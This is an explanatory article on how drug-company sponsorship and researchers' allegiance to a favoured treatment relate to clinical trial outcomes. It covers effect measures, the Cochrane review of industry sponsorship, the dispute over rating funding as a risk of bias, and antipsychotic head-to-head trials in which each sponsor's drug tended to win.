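# Researcher allegiance and sponsorship effects on study outcomes

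## What sponsorship and allegiance effects are and how they are measured

The sponsorship effect is the difference in a study's results or conclusions associated with funding from the maker of the product being tested. The allegiance effect is the tendency of studies to favour the treatment their researchers prefer, whatever the cause. Both matter because a product's maker usually has the strongest reason to pay for a test of it, and a therapy's inventor often has the strongest reason to run one. The James Lind Library's *Sponsor Bias* lists writings on the subject dating back to 1917, and the psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky raised the issue of the experimenter's "therapeutic allegiance" in 1975.

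In the EXCEL heart trial, both the sponsor and the researchers had a stake in the result. Cardiologists and surgeons compared bypass surgery with stents, which cardiologists thread in through a blood vessel, as treatments for disease of the left main coronary artery. Abbott Vascular, which made the stents and sponsored the trial, had a commercial stake because a good result would help sell them. The cardiologists would have had a stake even without Abbott, because they train to place stents and believe in them. The surgeons had the same attachment to bypass operations.

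After five years, the trial's main outcome, which combined death, stroke and heart attack, showed no difference, but deaths from any cause were more common among patients with stents. According to Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, the manuscript played down those deaths. The chair of the surgical committee resigned while the paper was going through submission, and the European surgeons' association later withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues present the case as one of specialty interest. But some of the trial's authors worked for Abbott and others had financial ties to it, and an outsider cannot tell from the episode how much the money mattered and how much loyalty to a specialty did.

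### Conflicts of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). Thompson distinguished primary interests, which come from a person's professional duties (such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research), from secondary interests such as financial gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about a primary one.

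A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this in 2009 in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced. Whether someone has a conflict also depends on the task. In an example from Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues, a surgeon who owns shares in a maker of artificial hips has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip arthritis but not when reviewing a paper on foot ulcers.

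Most secondary interests are respectable. The committee's list includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students. The committee thought policies could reasonably focus on money because it is easier to observe and count, but did not assume that money corrupts more. People in medicine disagree about whether a belief can create a conflict of interest at all. Researcher allegiance is the belief that a particular treatment is superior, often because the researcher created it, trained in it or teaches it.

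The committee argued that a study involves too many small judgments for outsiders to review, and that even a full review would probably not expose the motive. This answers researchers accused of a conflict, who often reply that people should look at their actual decisions. Because nobody can identify a researcher's preference from a single trial, the evidence on sponsorship and allegiance comes from statistical comparisons of large numbers of trials.

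### Measuring an effect across many studies

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual way to measure sponsorship effects, which is to collect the trials of a class of drugs or devices, sort them by declared funding, and compare the outcomes. Hundreds of such comparisons exist, and company-funded trials generally have more favourable outcomes. For allegiance effects, raters instead judge the researchers' allegiance from signs such as whether an author created one of the therapies. Analysts often treat funding as if it were the "intervention" in a medical study. The analogy is useful but has an important limit, because neither funding nor researchers' beliefs are assigned at random.

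The table gives the measures used in such comparisons. The definitions follow *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) and *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026). The numbers are invented. Several rows use the same 200 imaginary trials, in which 80 of the 100 with company funding and 60 of the 100 without it have favourable conclusions.

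| Measure | What it is | Example | Value if nothing differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) | Depression scores average 12 after therapy A and 15 after therapy B, with a standard deviation of 6: effect size 0.5 in A's favour | 0 |
| Risk ratio | Probability of an event in one group divided by its probability in the other | 80% ÷ 60% = 1.33 | 1 |
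| Odds ratio | The same comparison made with odds (cases with the event divided by cases without it) | (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 2.67 | 1 |
| Ratio of odds ratios | The odds ratio from one set of studies divided by the odds ratio from another | A drug's odds ratio for death is 0.60 in company-funded trials and 0.75 in the rest: 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80 | 1 |
| Correlation | How closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1 | Allegiance ratings and trial results correlate at 0.5 | 0 |
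| Share of variance explained | The correlation squared | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0% |
| Confidence interval | The range of values compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level | Risk ratio 1.33, interval 1.11 to 1.61 | The range includes 1 (for a ratio) or 0 (for a difference) |
| Meta-analysis | A weighted average of several studies' results, with more weight for more precise studies | Effect sizes of 0.6 (standard error 0.2) and 0.2 (standard error 0.1) average to 0.28 | As for the measure it averages |

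"Risk" here means probability, even when the event is welcome. The risk ratio and the odds ratio in the table describe the same data, yet the odds ratio is twice the risk ratio. The two are close only when the event is rare, and favourable conclusions are common. Reading the odds ratio of 2.67 as "2.67 times as likely" badly overstates the gap, since company-funded trials in the example are only a third more likely to be favourable. Higgins and colleagues note that this mistake is common in published work. The risk ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. For unfavourable conclusions (20% against 40%) it is 0.5, so in the same 200 trials, the company-funded ones are a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion and half as likely to reach an unfavourable one.

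Those ratios are based on papers' verdicts, whereas a ratio of odds ratios compares the measured benefit. The two can differ because a paper can report a modest benefit and still reach a very favorable conclusion. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* uses a ratio of odds ratios to compare small trials with large ones, and the same method can compare trials with two kinds of funder. When odds ratios below 1 mean benefit, a ratio below 1 means that the treatment looks better in the trials in the numerator.

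The meaning of a share of variance depends on which variance is being measured. If allegiance explains 25% of it, that normally means 25% of the variation in results between trials. It does not mean that a quarter of patients' improvement comes from the researchers' beliefs.

A confidence interval narrows as the data grow. With only 20 trials in each group and the same percentages, the interval around 1.33 would run from 0.88 to 2.03, and the data would be compatible with no sponsorship effect. The interval accounts only for chance, and meta-analysis has the same limit. Its most common form weights each study by one over the square of its standard error, so the more precise study in the table counts four times as much as the other (weights of 100 and 25). Random-effects versions also allow the true effect to differ from study to study. Neither version corrects for bias in the set of studies,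 and Deeks and colleagues warn that meta-analyses can be seriously misleading when reviewers neglect biases within studies and in what gets reported.

### Three stages at which a preference can act

A preference can affect a result when someone chooses what to test, when researchers design and run the study, and when they analyse and report it.

The choice of research question can influence a study's outcome before the first patient enrols. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* documents that a company can test its drug against a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, and so avoid comparison with a competitor's drug that might be just as good. A food company can fund research on obesity and exercise but not on diet. Such research may use sound methods and still produce what *The Science for Profit Model* calls "safe" outcomes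 for the funder, because of the choice of topic. Therapists can similarly choose to compare a therapy they favour with a full rival treatment or with a minimal version of supportive talk.

Many smaller decisions in a study's design and conduct can also introduce bias, such as how much of the rival drug patients get, which patients qualify and how long follow-up lasts. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, researchers with money at stake may unwittingly introduce bias when they enrol subjects or score subjective outcomes, and even the reading of objective measurements is not immune. In psychotherapy trials, the researcher's enthusiasm can also reach patients through the staff. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* raises the possibility that therapists commit themselves more fully to the treatment the team prefers and deliver the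 other one less well.

Sponsorship and allegiance can also affect the analysis and the write-up. Researchers can choose among statistical methods or decide which data to leave out. Outcome switching means reporting different main outcomes from those named in advance, without saying so. Researchers can also put an awkward finding where few readers will notice it, which was the complaint about EXCEL. Some studies may never be published. Publication bias occurs when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, and it can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate.

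These effects can occur without dishonesty. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and practices, and cautions against reading it as an attempt to skew results.

Randomisation and blinding protect only part of the middle stage. Cochrane, the international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research, used a checklist that shows what each safeguard does. Assigning patients at random, and hiding the next assignment from whoever enrols them, stops researchers from steering healthier patients into the favoured group. Blinding patients and staff keeps knowledge of the treatment from affecting their behaviour, and blinding assessors keeps it from affecting how they measure outcomes. The checklist covers selective reporting separately because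 none of these measures prevents it. They also do not prevent an unfair choice of comparison, so a perfectly randomised and blinded trial can still give the rival drug at too low a dose to work.

Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) point out in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* that psychotherapy trials cannot be double-blind, because therapists always know which therapy they are giving. An assessor who never learns the patient's group can still do the scoring. Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that commercial sponsorship can influence even studies with high methodological standards, through the framing of the question, the actual conduct of the study and incomplete reporting.

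### Why the favoured treatment might win

*Moving towards less biased research* (Yarborough, 2021) uses "bias" to mean any process, at any stage of inference, that tends to push results or conclusions systematically away from the truth. An association between preference and outcome does not by itself establish bias. Although bias is the explanation most people think of, at least three others are possible.

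A trial may favour the researcher's preferred treatment because that treatment really is better. Researchers form their beliefs partly from evidence, so a therapist who has watched a treatment succeed in earlier trials will come to prefer it. The treatment's effectiveness then explains both the preference and the next trial's favourable result. For this sort of reason, Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, insist on distinguishing allegiance as a possible confound from allegiance as a proved cause.

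Skill is harder to classify. The people who created a therapy have probably practised it for years and train others well. If the therapy does better in a trial because they deliver it expertly, the result is valid for expert delivery, but clinics without such experts may not match it. If they deliver the rival therapy poorly, the comparison is unfair, even if the cause is a difference in skill.

The last explanation is selection, which applies mainly to companies. A firm with ten candidate drugs will pay for large trials of the few that did well in early tests. Its trials would then succeed more often than those of a public funder that picks questions because the answer is in doubt, even if both ran every trial flawlessly. If selection alone explains the firm's higher success rate, readers have no reason to discount its results, as they would if the trials were biased.

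Comparing trials of the same two treatments run or funded by different sides is the most useful way to separate bias from true superiority and from the selection of promising products. Suppose A beats B when A's supporters are in charge, and B beats A when B's supporters are. Neither true superiority nor the selection of promising products can explain both results, because the treatments are the same. If A wins under either team, superiority becomes the better explanation. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, use pairs of studies to distinguish allegiance bias from the correlation alone, which they call an "allegiance association." The studies in each pair must match closely, because a reversal could have a cause other than bias if B's supporters treated sicker patients or gave A for half as many sessions.

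Another approach uses trials comparing treatments that work equally well. If researchers' preferences merely reflect real differences in efficacy, they should not predict which treatment does better in these trials. Munder and colleagues tested this prediction in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012). The approach's weakness is that it assumes equal efficacy, which must be established with evidence from outside the trials being examined.

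Neither design separates bias from skill, because a team that is better at its own therapy would produce the same reversals as a team that is biased towards it. This matters less for drugs, since taking a pill requires no training. For psychotherapy, one option is a trial in which each therapy's own proponents plan and supervise its delivery, so that neither side can attribute a poor result to opponents delivering its therapy badly. Another is to run all the treatments at several sites under investigators with different allegiances, as *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) did with three treatments for binge eating. Researchers can then check whether the ranking of the treatments changes from site to site. If it does, independent raters can score recordings of the sessions for how well the therapists delivered each treatment. If the advantage of the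 investigators' preferred treatment disappears once delivery is equal, that suggests that skill was the cause, whereas bias is more likely if the advantage remains.

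## Industry-funded drug and device studies taken together

People who argue that company money affects medical research usually cite a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). Lundh and colleagues pooled the findings of 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

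| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

Studies of industry funding define a "favourable" result in different ways. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, note that some researchers score a trial's written conclusions while others score its reported outcomes. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) used a fairly strict definition in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*. They called a trial positive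 if its main outcome showed a benefit and the confidence interval did not include the value for no effect. They also counted a trial as positive if it aimed only to show that a treatment was not appreciably worse than another and did so.

"Sponsorship" is defined just as loosely, and the blog Absolutely Maybe criticises the Cochrane review for not defining it precisely. When a company gave a trial free drugs but no money, Hughes and colleagues classed the trial as not industry-funded, whereas Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted the drugs as company funding. The pooled ratios combine studies that classified sponsorship in different ways.

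Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They describe the harms results as similar, but the confidence interval is so wide that company-funded studies could be a third less likely to report favourable harms results, or almost three times as likely, as other studies. They found no difference between drugs and devices in the strength of the association between sponsorship and favourable conclusions, though only four papers addressed this. Another 19 papers reported the size of the treatment effect, but in formats too different to pool. The review therefore estimates how often company-funded studies report favourable findings, but not how much they inflate a treatment's benefit.

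### What a risk ratio of 1.27 means

Suppose 50 of every 100 independently funded studies have favourable efficacy results. A risk ratio of 1.27 then means about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies do (interval about 59 to 69), or 14 more. If bias produced all 14, about one in five favourable company-funded results would not have been favourable with independent funding. If some of the 14 come from better drugs, the proportion is lower.

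The answer depends on the assumed base rate. A ratio of 1.27 raises 70 in 100 to 89, but it would raise 80 in 100 to more than 100, which is impossible, so the ratio cannot be 1.27 in every field of medicine.

A ratio below 1 means that conclusions agree with results less often in company-funded studies than in independent ones. If they agree in 90 of every 100 independent studies, the estimated ratio implies that they agree in about 75 of every 100 company-funded ones. The most likely explanation is that some company-funded papers reach conclusions more favourable than their data support, though the estimate comes from only six papers and its interval almost reaches 1.

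In 2003 Joel Lexchin, later one of the Cochrane authors, and three colleagues pooled 18 comparisons and obtained an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) for results that favoured the sponsor. Much of the difference between 4.05 and the Cochrane figure of 1.27 arises because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a risk ratio. If 50% of studies without company funding had favourable results, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80% of company-funded studies did, a risk ratio of 1.6. If the former share were 65%, the latter would be 88%, a risk ratio of less than 1.4. In one of the comparisons, based on trials in five major medical journals, 87% of company-funded trials and 65% of the others had positive outcomes, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.5 and a risk ratio of 1.34.

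The two reviews also covered different material. Seven of Lexchin's 18 comparisons concerned economic analyses, such as studies of whether a drug is worth its cost. Database searches found only 13 of the 30 papers in the 2003 review. The rest came from the authors' own files, outside experts and reference lists, and papers with striking results may be easier to find that way. The review's finding on research quality has lasted. None of the 13 papers that had looked at research methods reported that company-funded studies were of poorer quality. Lexchin and colleagues suspected unfair comparison treatments and publication bias instead.

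### What risk-of-bias ratings check and miss

The Cochrane review also found that company-funded studies did no worse on random assignment, concealing the next assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias ratings cannot explain.

The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. It suggests that the flaws on the checklist do not explain the gap, but it does not show that some other bias does, because the selection of promising drugs could also explain it. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of non-randomised groups can support.

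But the ratings can miss bias because they do not cover the wording of a paper's conclusions or unfair comparisons, such as poorly chosen doses of rival drugs in some antipsychotic trials.

The choice of outcome can matter too. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a blood test or scan, that stands in for something patients experience, such as a stroke. Hughes and colleagues examined 1,533 trials published in three leading journals between 2015 and 2019. They found surrogate main outcomes in 49% of company-funded trials and 36% of the rest. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado studied 509 trials from the same journals and calculated the odds of a good outcome for patients on the new treatment relative to the control group. In drug trials with surrogate outcomes, the odds ratio was 4.10 with company funding and 1.66 with non-profit funding. In drug trials with clinical outcomes, such as death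 or symptoms, they found no difference between funders.

A drug's effect on a surrogate can be real and accurately measured, but readers may wrongly assume a matching benefit to patients. This may be why the gap between company-funded and non-profit trials appears in only one kind of outcome, although the two groups of trials also tested different drugs.

Ratings of published trials also don't cover unpublished data. Early company-funded trials of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) suggested that it reduced hospital admissions and serious complications, and governments stockpiled it. According to Hughes and colleagues, a later Cochrane review found that 60% of the patient data from the large placebo-controlled treatment trials had never been published. With those data included, the drug looked less effective against complications.

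### The defence of industry trials

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, cites an estimated median cost of $21.4 million for a company-funded phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before approval. This cost gives companies a strong incentive to pick promising drugs to test. Hughes and colleagues suggest such selection as one possible reason why 82% of the company-funded trials in their sample were positive, compared with 54% of the others.

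Lexchin and colleagues replied in 2003 that researchers cannot predict trial results. This is a weak general answer because a company with good results from an earlier phase knows something about its drug's chances. Selection of promising drugs is a weaker explanation for why conclusions agree with results less often in company-funded papers, because a better drug should improve both. It also cannot explain a set of head-to-head trials in which each company's drug beats the others in that company's own trials. The Cochrane review's main ratio cannot show how much selection matters because it pools trials of different drugs.

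The haematologist Benjamin Djulbegovic raised an ethical difficulty for the selection defence. Under the uncertainty principle, doctors should assign patients at random only when they are substantially uncertain which treatment is better. If researchers follow this principle, new treatments should win roughly half the time over many trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues tested this in 2000 on 136 trials for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Results were positive in 54 of the 101 non-profit trials (53%), close to the prediction, and in 26 of the 35 company-funded trials (74%). Sixty per cent of the company-funded trials compared a new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, against 21% of the publicly funded ones.

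If companies succeed because they choose to test drugs they already know are better, they are knowingly giving the control group worse treatment, so their trials might be unfair even if the results are unbiased. But a 74% success rate still means about one failure in four, and doctors could be unsure about each drug beforehand even if most turn out to work. Djulbegovic's stronger argument concerns the choice of control. When a good treatment already exists, testing a new drug against placebo may confirm something that was in little doubt, and it doesn't show whether the new drug is better than the existing one.

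Defenders also say that industry trials are large and well run. The statistician Jonathan Sterne said in a 2013 talk, *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run them. The evidence supports the claim that they are well run. In Hughes and colleagues' sample, 47% of company-funded trials were double-blind, against 25% of the others, and companies more often posted their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov (78% against 41%). The evidence that they are large is weaker. The median company-funded trial in that sample had 557 patients, against 648 for the others, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found no significant difference in size.

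Suspicion of industry can also be unfair. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which specialists in internal medicine read summaries of invented trials, identical except for the stated funder. The doctors rated the methods lower when the summary named a drug company as the funder.

The last argument in defence of company-funded trials is that other funders ask different questions. In Hughes and colleagues' sample, 81% of company-funded trials tested drugs, compared with half of the rest, which more often tested procedures and other kinds of care. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found 45 non-profit trials of interventions to change behaviour and none funded by companies alone. Excluding those 45 trials hardly changed the non-profit result, so they do not explain the gap between non-profit and company-funded trials.

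Because of these differences, comparing all company-funded trials with all others is a poor way to measure bias, although the choice of research question can itself favour the company.

### Comparing similar trials

It is fairer to compare trials with different funders within the same meta-analysis, because they address much the same question and the drug and the disease are less likely to explain a difference. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies that made this comparison, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). A ratio below 1 means that company-funded trials show larger benefits, but this difference was small and could be due to chance.

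The average combined two kinds of study with different results. In studies of only whether a company had paid for the trial, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), with no sign of exaggeration. In studies of the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). At that ratio, a treatment with an odds ratio for death of 0.80 in an independent trial would have one of about 0.70 in a trial at risk of funder influence. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but it included only eight studies and they called for confirmation. The finding suggests that readers should ask who controlled a trial's design, analysis and reporting, as well as who paid for it.

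The 0.95 here is compatible with the Cochrane review's 1.27. The Cochrane figure is based on how often results were favourable, which companies can increase by choosing promising drugs or easy comparisons. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis removes much of that advantage and leaves mainly differences in how researchers ran and reported similar trials. If both figures are about right, a good part of the sponsorship effect comes from what companies choose to test and what they test it against.

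Many of the same researchers are now combining the original data from such studies in a larger project called COMFIT. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, describe a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. Their preliminary ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), from a single contributing study that supplied about a fifth of the data. This suggests that commercially funded trials modestly exaggerate effects, even when compared with similar trials. The method must exclude any meta-analysis in which all the trials had the same type of funding, so it cannot assess a drug that only its maker has tested. Funding was unreported for 35% of the trials in the database.

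Several other studies have found no difference, but most were too small to rule one out:

- In cardiovascular medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* puts the ratio of odds ratios at 1.01. Only 12% of the trials had no industry funding, and the researchers say they may have missed an association for that reason.
- In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives positive main outcomes for 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, yet the risk ratio is 1.26, almost the same as the Cochrane figure.
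- Across surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies, of which five found a significant association and six did not.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 89% of 409 industry-funded trials favoured the intervention. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of a sponsorship effect, because researchers may cite successful trials more often, whoever pays for them.

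The philosopher Francesc Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, proposes abandoning the idea of funding bias, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or produced compelling evidence of systematic error in the sponsor's favour. The paper uses a case study to show that one cannot assume company-funded studies give different results. This is a fair warning against dismissing a trial because of who paid for it. But one case cannot show that funding has no effect elsewhere, and the argument depends on a narrow definition of bias as systematic error in a study's results. By that definition, an accurate comparison with a badly chosen rival treatment is not biased, although it may still mislead a doctor choosing between the two.

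### Whether to score funding as a risk of bias

Cochrane's reviewers have argued for years about whether their risk-of-bias tool should include funding. In 2013 the tool covered six sources of bias, with an optional "other" category. Sterne opposed both making funding a standard item and classing industry-funded studies as high risk. Lisa Bero, who also co-wrote the Cochrane review, wanted the item added, arguing that funding fits the definition of bias and that empirical evidence links it to results. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* (Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2016) lists the omission of funding among the published criticisms of the tool.

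Whether reviewers should rate funding separately depends on whether they can detect its effects directly. If funding distorts a trial only through faults such as poor blinding or selective reporting, reviewers can rate those faults, and a separate mark for funding would penalise them twice. Bero replied that this assumes reviewers can identify every mechanism and measure it perfectly. The Cochrane review's findings on methods suggest that they cannot, unless selection explains the whole gap. A simple funding item would still be crude, because it would give the same mark to a trial that a company designed and analysed as to one it only paid for. It also would not help reviewers tell good trials from bad if a company had funded every trial of a drug.

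While the dispute continued, some reviewers included funding or conflicts of interest in their risk-of-bias assessments. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews* (Lundh, 2018) reports that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews did so. In 2015, during work on a new version of the main risk-of-bias tool, Cochrane's Bias Methods Group decided to develop a separate tool for conflicts of interest.

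That tool, Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, has reviewers answer a series of questions about a trial's funders and researchers, decide whether there is "notable concern" about conflicts of interest, and judge how good their information is. Reviewers can therefore consider funding without treating every company-funded trial as flawed. They can already use an unpublished version, and the main publications on TACIT and COMFIT were expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

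## Antipsychotic trials that each favoured their sponsor's drug

The best-known trials in which the winner changed with the sponsor compared second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia, with one another. Heres, Davis and colleagues examined 42 reports of such head-to-head trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). A maker of one of the drugs compared had fully or partly funded 32 of the trials, and 30 of the reports on those trials had abstracts.

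The researchers hid the drugs' names and doses in the 30 abstracts and gave them to two physicians who did not know who had funded each trial. The physicians rated on a six-point scale which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on the direction every time, and 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug.

Some of these wins were narrow. The lowest score that counted as a win meant that the drugs were about equal but the sponsor's had minor advantages. Even so, without a sponsorship effect the sponsor's drug should win about half the time, because one company's win in a head-to-head trial is the other's loss. It could win more often if the makers of the best drugs ran most of the trials, so the results for particular pairs of drugs matter.

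### Winners that change with the sponsor

Heres and colleagues sorted the reports by drug pair and sponsor. The table shows two of their five pairs.

| Drugs compared | Sponsor (its drug) | Reports favouring the sponsor's drug | Reports favouring the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine and risperidone | Eli Lilly (olanzapine) | 5 | 0 |
| Olanzapine and risperidone | Janssen (risperidone) | 3 | 1 |
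| Ziprasidone and olanzapine | Pfizer (ziprasidone) | 1 | 1 |
| Ziprasidone and olanzapine | Eli Lilly (olanzapine) | 2 | 0 |

Olanzapine won all five of the comparisons with risperidone that Lilly sponsored, but only one of the four that Janssen sponsored. The second pair of drugs gives much weaker evidence of a sponsorship effect, because olanzapine won three of the four comparisons in that pair, including one that Pfizer paid for, as one might expect if it were the better drug.

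Not every drug can beat the others, because an average effect on a single scale is a number. If olanzapine lowers symptom scores by 20 points and risperidone lowers them by 18, risperidone cannot also be the more effective drug in the same patients at the same doses. The circle in the paper's title is impossible for the same reason: if olanzapine beats risperidone and risperidone beats quetiapine, olanzapine must beat quetiapine. (None of the five pairs includes quetiapine, so the evidence for the full circle is thinner than the title suggests.)

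The trials could all be accurate if they used different doses, patients or outcomes. Sara Corya, then a medical director at Lilly, offered a similar defence in Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, a reprint of a 2006 Washington Post article, saying that conflicting results do not cancel each other out and that they help doctors understand the strengths of different drugs. This defence is reasonable if one trial measures hallucinations and another measures weight gain, but less convincing when two abstracts each present their own sponsor's drug as more effective against the same illness.

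*Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter about the Heres paper, compares two of those abstracts with the trials' results. In a Lilly trial, olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract emphasised olanzapine's greater efficacy. In a Janssen trial, the same drugs did not differ on 33 of 37 measures, including the main outcomes chosen in advance, but the abstract emphasised risperidone's greater efficacy.

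Pooled results also look more consistent than the abstracts. *A meta-analysis of head-to-head comparisons of second-generation antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. On symptom scores, olanzapine did better than risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone, and risperidone did better than quetiapine and ziprasidone, so the ranking was not circular. Industry sponsorship made little difference to these results, which suggests that it affected what the abstracts emphasised more than the symptom scores.

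### How a design can favour one drug

Two members of Heres's team read the full reports and looked for features that could have helped the sponsor's drug. All the features they found could have done so without false data.

The rival drug's dose is the clearest example. In Lilly's first large trial against risperidone, doctors could give 4 to 12 mg of risperidone a day, and the typical dose was 7.2 mg. Janssen objected that the average dose in American practice was about 4.7 mg. Studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg, with more movement side effects (such as stiffness and tremor) and no extra benefit at higher doses. Patients with more side effects are more likely to drop out, and in Lilly's trial 47.3% of the risperidone patients completed the 28 weeks, compared with 57.6% of the olanzapine patients. The minimum also prevented doctors from reducing the dose below 4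 mg when side effects appeared.

Janssen then ran its own trial with 2 to 6 mg of risperidone. In the first eight weeks, risperidone did better on hallucinations, delusions, anxiety and depression. According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Lilly's researchers said that their dose range was consistent with the US-approved label and that several of the trials that established risperidone in the US had used comparable doses. Heres and colleagues accept that the designers of the earliest trials probably did not have the newer dose findings, but they found that risperidone's competitors consistently used higher doses of risperidone than its manufacturer did.

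A trial can favour its sponsor's drug by giving too high a dose of the rival, which makes it look hard to tolerate, or too low a dose, which makes it look less effective. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Some trials in patients whom earlier drugs had not helped gave an average of less than 400 mg of clozapine a day, although other research had found 600 or even 900 mg highly effective.

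The speed of dose increases matters most in short trials. Doctors must raise risperidone and clozapine in steps, whereas patients can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, a rival drug whose dose rises slowly has less time to work before the final measurement, but raising the dose quickly may cause more side effects.

Entry rules can favour the sponsor's drug by admitting patients who have already taken the rival drug without success. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, so by then many potential participants had already tried it. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in each group had taken risperidone without success. The 30 assigned to risperidone would probably do badly on it again, while the 30 assigned to the new drug would be trying it for the first time. Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom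 reported whether such patients had been excluded.

The right dose also depends on the type of symptom. Amisulpride works at 50 to 300 mg a day against "negative" symptoms such as apathy and withdrawal, but patients with hallucinations or delusions need 400 to 800 mg. A trial that gives the low dose to patients with both kinds of symptom undertreats their hallucinations or delusions.

Some trials followed an acute phase of up to eight weeks with a continuation phase of up to a year, and let only the patients who had responded continue. This is acceptable in a study of relapse, but it can mislead in a study of how well a drug works. If 60 of 100 patients respond to the rival and 40 of 100 respond to the sponsor's drug, the continuation phase compares 60 successes with 40 successes. The average improvement in the two groups may look the same, because the comparison excludes the 60 patients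 who did not respond to the sponsor's drug. The groups are also no longer the ones random assignment created.

Trials of memory and thinking often used batteries of tests, which creates a problem of multiple comparisons. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. With 25 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower. About half of the false alarms will favour the sponsor's drug, and researchers can put those in the abstract. They can correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Heres and colleagues found that one group made this correction in one study but not in a comparable one.

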